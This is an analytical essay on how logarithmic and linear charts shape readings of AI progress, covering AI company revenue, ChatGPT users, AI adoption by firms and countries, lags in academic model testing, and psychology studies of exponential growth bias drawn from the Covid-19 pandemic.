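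On a logarithmic chart, an accounting method that raises a company's reported revenue by 40 per cent moves its line up by a fixed distance without changing its slope. Growth rates are therefore safer to compare than levels, as long as the share of partner sales stays roughly constant. The date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI is less certain. If the same method raised OpenAI's April revenue by 40 per cent, OpenAI would still have been ahead, with about $34 billion. Muppidi thought Anthropic was probably ahead even allowing for the accounting, and the $47 billion that Fortune reports for May would probably have put it ahead under either method.

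Anthropic has stayed in front since then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and, from an unnamed source, $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's lead grew from $4.8 billion to $7 billion in one quarter, but the ratio of its revenue to OpenAI's stayed at 1.7 because both companies grew by nearly half. A linear chart would have understated the growth of OpenAI, which was now the follower. OpenAI's recovery seems to have been brief. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources, says the company's run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, largely because the new GPT-6.2 did not impress customers. *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*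 says Reuters could not immediately verify this.

In August, Epoch AI (2026) published a logarithmic chart that showed the order of the companies correctly but was a poor guide to their size. It showed their combined revenue growing at yearly rates of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold so far in 2026. Anthropic's own run rate had doubled about every two and a half months between the end of 2025 and July. Three more months at that pace would have brought it to about $150 billion at the end of October. A straight line through the run rates at the end of 2025 and in July gives $89 billion, much closer to the actual $81 billion. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply.

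Revenue may also be the wrong measure of who leads. Vinod Khosla, who has an obvious interest as an early investor in OpenAI, argues in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) that tokens matter more, because OpenAI has cut its prices and is gaining a larger share of the tokens that customers use. A company that halves its prices and doubles its sales volume has the same revenue, so growth in use may not show up in revenue on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

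### ChatGPT's users

The logarithmic scale is much less helpful for comparing user numbers. OpenAI said in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. By September 2026 it had about 1.2 billion. That figure is consistent with PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which reports that OpenAI told investors it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. The number of weekly users therefore grew twelvefold in 34 months, which is 3.6 doublings. Three more doublings would give ChatGPT 9.6 billion users, over a billion more than the world's population.

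The slowdown is already visible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, so the first three doublings took 23 months. Over the next 11 months the number grew by only half, a pace of one doubling every 19 months. Yet ChatGPT gained about 36 million users a month in those 11 months, compared with 30 million a month before. Growth had more than halved on a logarithmic scale but had risen slightly on a linear one. An advertiser who pays for each person reached would care about linear growth.

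Log-odds can't settle the matter here because the ceiling is uncertain. With the world's population as the ceiling, the log-odds also rose less than half as fast in the later period, so a shortage of people does not explain the slowdown. A logistic curve through the three figures levels off at about 1.5 billion users, which would mean that ChatGPT has nearly finished growing. But three figures are far too few to make that estimate reliable. If the latest figure had been 1.3 billion instead of 1.2 billion, the estimated ceiling would be about 1.7 billion.

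As with test scores, the ceiling helps followers catch up. A rival with 300 million weekly users would be two doublings behind ChatGPT and could reach ChatGPT's current size, but ChatGPT can't double three more times because it would then need more users than there are people in the world.

### American firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. On its broader question, which covers any business function, the share that said yes rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, and forecasts of its growth differ by years depending on whether they extrapolate on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

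| What stays constant | Months until 50% of firms use AI | Months until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per month (linear) | 56 | 136 |
| Percentage growth (exponential) | 33 | 56 |
| Rise in log-odds (logistic) | 40 | 111 |

The exponential forecast passes 100 per cent after five years, so it must fail before then. The linear forecast assumes that adoption never speeds up, although most technologies have spread fastest in the middle of their rise. The logistic forecast is the most plausible, but it rests on little data. If the true shares were 18.5 and 21.5 per cent, which would round to about the same figures, the logistic forecast would have half of firms using AI after 55 months instead of 40.

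The wording of the question matters more than the rounding. The Bureau's older question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and late in 2025 around one firm in ten said yes. The newer question covers more kinds of use, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within weeks. On a logarithmic chart, this change in wording would look like very rapid growth.

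### Lags between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long after invention countries adopted 15 earlier technologies, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of each country's adoption curve, since a late start moves the curve to the right, while lighter use moves it down.

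The delay before a country adopts a technology and the gap in how intensively people use it can change in opposite directions. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been adopting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but that the difference in how intensively people used those technologies after adoption had grown.

Microsoft's AI diffusion reports measure only the share of people who use AI at all. Microsoft counts users on devices that run its software and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. Its report on the second half of 2025, subtitled *A Widening Digital Divide*, found that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in richer countries (the "Global North") used generative AI, up from 22.9 per cent half a year earlier. In poorer countries the share rose from 13.1 to 14.1 per cent.

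| Measure of the gap | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Ratio of shares | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Log-odds | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The divide widened in percentage points but hardly changed on the other two measures. Microsoft's subtitle is fair as a description of how many people are missing out, because a difference in percentage points corresponds directly to a number of people. It is weak as a claim about which group of countries is spreading AI faster, since adoption grew by about 8 per cent in both.

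These shares do not show when the richer countries passed 14.1 per cent, so we cannot calculate the exact lag. If they had always grown at their latest pace, they would have passed it in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. They must have passed it later and climbed faster than they do now, so the backward-looking lag at the end of 2025 was at most about three years. The forward-looking lag was longer, since the poorer countries would need about four years at their recent pace to reach 24.7 per cent.

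### How fast AI can spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, however capable it becomes. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. Each step has its own speed limit. In medicine, criminal justice and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations often still rely on simple statistical models that are decades old. Elsewhere the limit is how quickly firms can reorganise. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. It took them about four decades to redesign buildings, production lines and jobs around electricity.

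Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that generative AI has been an exception. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used it, but point out that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same objection applies to the figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, which counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with it all day.

If they are right, a short lag in capability matters little for the economy. A hospital that needs five years to reorganise its work around AI loses almost nothing by starting with a model that is six months behind.

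Revenue is the best evidence against them. Customers are unlikely to have raised their spending with Anthropic ninefold in a year if they could not use what they bought. But this spending may come from a small group. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the number of customers spending over a million dollars a year had doubled to 1,000 in about two months, while the Census Bureau's figures show the share of American firms using AI rising by half a percentage point a month. Spending can grow rapidly among heavy users, many of them programmers, while AI spreads slowly everywhere else.

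The argument is also about organisations that have something to lose, but a criminal can use a new model to break into computers without a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory.

### The models that researchers test

Academic researchers are slow adopters too, which affects what everyone else believes AI can do. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), first posted in May and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, education, coding, scientific reasoning and other fields. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 search results for January 2022 to April 2026, and kept 18,574 papers. They then compared the ECI score of the strongest model each paper tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

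Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and the median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points behind the frontier. That is about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. They preferred points to months because developers often release a strong and a weak model on the same day, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and release dates don't distinguish between the two. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. A constant lag can't explain that growth, since the ECI frontier has risen roughly in a straight line.

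The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text could be checked gave the date of the test. For the rest, the estimate assumes that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if those tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if they took place a year before it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52 points, or about three months of frontier progress. Researchers who record the date may also take more care over which model they test, so 3.52 could be too low for the whole literature. But the estimate that is three times as high depends on an assumed delay, so it is less certain than its decimal places suggest.

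The gap also varied widely between papers. About 17 per cent tested the best model available, while 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing newer than the GPT-3.5 generation, and their median gap was 29 points, or about two years. Some of these papers named their model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they instead assigned such papers a model based on the paper's date, the median for the whole sample fell to 9 points. The gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3 points, and largest in education, at almost 13.

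Using an old model does not make a paper wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. They also found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. But readers can be misled if they generalise from the results, and the abstracts encourage this. An estimated 52.5 per cent state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. Readers also see the results later than the researchers do. In April 2026, the models in newly published papers were on average 22 points below that month's frontier, so a doctor who read a paper on the day it appeared was typically learning about AI from more than a year and a half earlier.

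## How people read logarithmic and linear charts

The best-known chart of AI progress, METR's graph of time horizons, has a logarithmic vertical axis. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the graph remarkable mainly because the axis is logarithmic, so its straight line represents steady doubling. A reader who overlooks the axis sees only a line that rises steadily. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge exponential growth, and during the Covid-19 pandemic several groups tested whether the choice of axis affects those judgments.

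### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people the early values of exponentially growing series and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In one task, a yearly figure multiplied by e (about 2.7) each year, and participants had to estimate its value in the tenth year, which was e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants estimated less than half of that.

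A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarises the results in a simple model. If the series really grows by a factor of eᵇ at each step, people continue it with a factor of

α × e^(βb),

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. Take a series that doubles at each step. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person expects the next value to be only 15 per cent higher, and after five steps expects a doubling where the series has grown 32-fold.

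This tendency is called *exponential growth bias*, which Stango and Zinman define as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*). It occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. But a low answer is a mistake only if the series keeps growing exponentially. Someone who expects pollution or prices to level off may have good reason to give a low answer.

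The size of the bias depends on how researchers present the growth. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found much smaller errors when people extended a falling series instead of a rising one. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked groups of 102 to 116 people how far a disease would spread, giving some groups a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

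| Question | Biased, given a growth rate | Biased, given a doubling time | Median answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | 65% | 41% | 5,000 and 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Fast spread (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | 90% | 67% | 15,000 and 256,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast spread to the slow one | 94% | 87% | 8,600 and 82,000 | about 985,000 |

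METR's practice of quoting doubling times should therefore help its readers, though two-thirds of the people who were given a doubling time for the fast spread were still biased. People in both groups did worst on the question about avoided cases. That question is the closest to a comparison of AI developers, because answering it means estimating the difference between two quantities that grow exponentially at different rates.

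### Which axis people understand better

*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they continued linear trends precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, so it ought to reduce the misperception of exponential growth.

In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers 20 charts each for *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021). Each chart covered the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic, and the volunteers estimated the number of cases on day 30. The axis for cases was either linear or logarithmic. It ended at either 1,000, which suited the data so far, or 10,000, as if the chart also had to fit a country with a more advanced outbreak.

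Estimates were mostly too low, and the worst came from linear charts with the longer axis. Axis length made no difference on logarithmic charts. Estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct for the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by an average of 31 per cent a day. For the three fastest, logarithmic charts were mostly no better than linear charts with a suitable axis.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed 2,074 Americans a chart of Covid-19 deaths in the United States up to 18 April 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. They were asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. The study's regression implies that about 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly,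 against 41 per cent of the logarithmic group. For a similar question about an invented disease, which nobody could answer from the news, the figures were about 92 and 10 per cent.

Ten per cent is far worse than guessing. Most readers of the logarithmic chart apparently took a flattening line to mean a smaller increase. The question was about the absolute increase, which a linear chart displays directly. Romano and colleagues didn't ask about percentage growth, which would have favoured the logarithmic chart.

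Romano and colleagues also asked participants to forecast total deaths a week ahead. The total was 39,014 on 18 April and 54,256 on 25 April. About 41 per cent of the linear group and 30 per cent of the logarithmic group gave an answer within the 95 per cent range of a standard statistical forecast. The logarithmic group's answers tended to be too high, whereas exponential growth bias would have made them too low. This may be partly because small visual errors become large numerical ones on a logarithmic axis. If the labels rise tenfold at each step, placing the line a tenth of a step too high turns 54,256 into about 68,000, which the study would have counted as unreasonable.

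Two features of the experiments could explain why their results differ. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers before the test, but newspaper readers usually get only the chart. Their imaginary epidemics were also still growing by 22 to 29 per cent a day at the end, while American deaths were growing by less than 5 per cent a day. A logarithmic chart probably helps most when growth is fast and the reader knows what the axis means. METR's graph shows fast growth, but many of its readers may not understand its axis.

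### Whether the axis changes opinions

Romano and colleagues also claim that the axis changes policy preferences. After adjusting for participants' other answers, including whether they had understood the chart, they found that people shown the linear chart wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer than those shown the logarithmic one, but supported the closures less strongly. Without the adjustment, the difference in closing time is about two days and well within chance (p = 0.46), and the axis has no detectable effect on support for closures, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks.

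The adjustment is a problem because the chart affected those answers. Very few people who saw the logarithmic chart answered the question about the invented disease correctly, and very few who saw the linear chart got it wrong. Comparing people who gave the same answer therefore means comparing typical members of one group with unusual members of the other. The unadjusted comparison is safer because the charts were assigned at random. In that comparison, the linear group was only slightly more worried about the health crisis (p = 0.08).

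Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) had found something similar in Canada, in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support for Confinement*. Between 3 and 5 April 2020, they surveyed 2,500 people in three groups. One group saw a linear chart of Canadian cases, one saw a logarithmic chart and one saw no chart. Everyone then rated their support for the stay-at-home instruction from 0 to 10 and said when they expected nearly everyone to be allowed back to work. The three groups gave practically the same answers to both questions.

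The charts had little room to raise support, because 54 per cent of respondents gave the maximum score. This can't explain why the expected date of return didn't change either. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds, or had already seen both kinds of chart in the news. They could not tell which explanation was right, and they warn against generalising their result to other settings.

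Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, did change people's opinions, but with instructions instead of a different axis. They ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth over the period by 46 per cent. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

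In the second study, half of the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely than the other participants' estimates did, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019). In the third, everyone knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and predicted the number 15 days later, after five doublings (a 32-fold increase). Participants who estimated each doubling in turn gave final figures 173 per cent higher than participants who estimated the final number in one step, and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024).

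The third study is more convincing than the second because both groups had the same facts and only one worked through them. The warning in the second study might have increased support just by sounding alarming. Lammers and colleagues also collected their data when one in four Americans opposed social distancing, so more people could be persuaded than in Canada. Changing a chart's axis, by contrast, leaves readers to do the arithmetic themselves.

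### Covid-19 as an analogy for AI

No published experiment appears to have compared how people read METR's graph, or any other chart of AI progress, on logarithmic and linear axes, so the pandemic studies are indirect evidence. People in 2020 knew what a death or an infection was and had followed the figures for weeks, while few people have an intuitive sense of a 50 per cent time horizon. Unfamiliarity could make the choice of axis matter more, because readers have less knowledge to rely on, but nobody has tested this.

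Some writers use the bias to explain disagreement about AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness", and cites as an example a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers that questioned METR's forecast. The experiments don't support that use of the idea, because they tested people who extended a series by intuition. Researchers who argue from data for a different forecast may be right, or may be wrong for other reasons.

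Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, compared the debate about AI with the early Covid-19 pandemic in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", published on 27 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he recalled that politicians and journalists were slow to take the pandemic seriously long after the trend had made its timing and scale obvious. He thought people make a similar mistake when they see AI still making programming errors and conclude that it will never match humans, even though it could hardly program at all a few years earlier.

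Critics reply that epidemics do not stay exponential. Known American cases reached about 200,000 by the end of March 2020. If they had continued to double every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population in early May. Growth may stop being exponential even sooner. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* found that a straight line fitted the number of Germans falling ill each day before the lockdown far better than an exponential did (R² of 0.96 against 0.42). When daily cases rise linearly, the total still accelerates, but much less than it would under exponential growth.

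Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that no process can grow forever, and uses epidemics as the classic example of an S-shaped curve, but argues that this does not answer forecasts of AI progress. Saying that growth must slow is useful only with an estimate of when. The size of the population sets an upper limit on an epidemic, and people's behaviour can slow the spread long before that, but no comparable upper limit is known for AI capability.

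The analogy is weaker on the cause of the growth. Each infected person infects others, which is a reason to expect exponential growth while most people remain susceptible. AI's exponential trends have depended on companies multiplying their spending and finding better algorithms, and they may not keep doing so. Covid-19 is therefore good evidence that commentators can ignore a trend until very late, but we can't use it to predict how long AI's trends will last.

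### What each axis hides

In spring 2020, Britain's COVID-19 outbreak followed Italy's with a delay, much as some AI developers trail the frontier. Hutzler and colleagues plotted the two outbreaks together. Britain's early exponential growth was hard to see on a linear axis scaled to Italy's figures but obvious on one scaled to Britain's. On a logarithmic axis, the two countries' curves looked alike.

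The same thing happens with the leader and follower from the earlier worked example. Both time horizons double every four months, and the follower is eight months behind. This time the leader starts at 1 hour and the follower at 15 minutes. The table gives the height of each line on a chart 100 millimetres tall. The linear axis runs from 0 to 256 hours, and the logarithmic axis runs from 15 minutes to 256 hours.

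| Month | Leader and follower (hours) | Difference (hours) | Heights on the linear chart (mm) | Heights on the logarithmic chart (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 20 and 0 |
| 8 | 4 and 1 | 3 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 40 and 20 |
| 16 | 16 and 4 | 12 | 6.3 and 1.6 | 60 and 40 |
| 24 | 64 and 16 | 48 | 25 and 6.3 | 80 and 60 |
| 32 | 256 and 64 | 192 | 100 and 25 | 100 and 80 |

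On the linear chart, the follower's line rises only 1.5 millimetres in the first 16 months, about the thickness of a bold line, even though the follower's horizon grows 16-fold. A reader would probably conclude that the follower had made no progress. On the logarithmic chart, the initial difference of 45 minutes and the final difference of 192 hours both take up 20 millimetres. A reader who judges the gap by eye would miss that the difference in hours has grown 256-fold.

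The range of the axis also affects the distance between the lines. If the logarithmic axis started at one second, to make room for much older models, that distance would shrink from 20 millimetres to 10.

On both charts, the eight-month lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. It is easy to measure anywhere on the logarithmic chart, but on the linear chart it is easy to measure only near the end, after the follower's line has risen visibly above the bottom.
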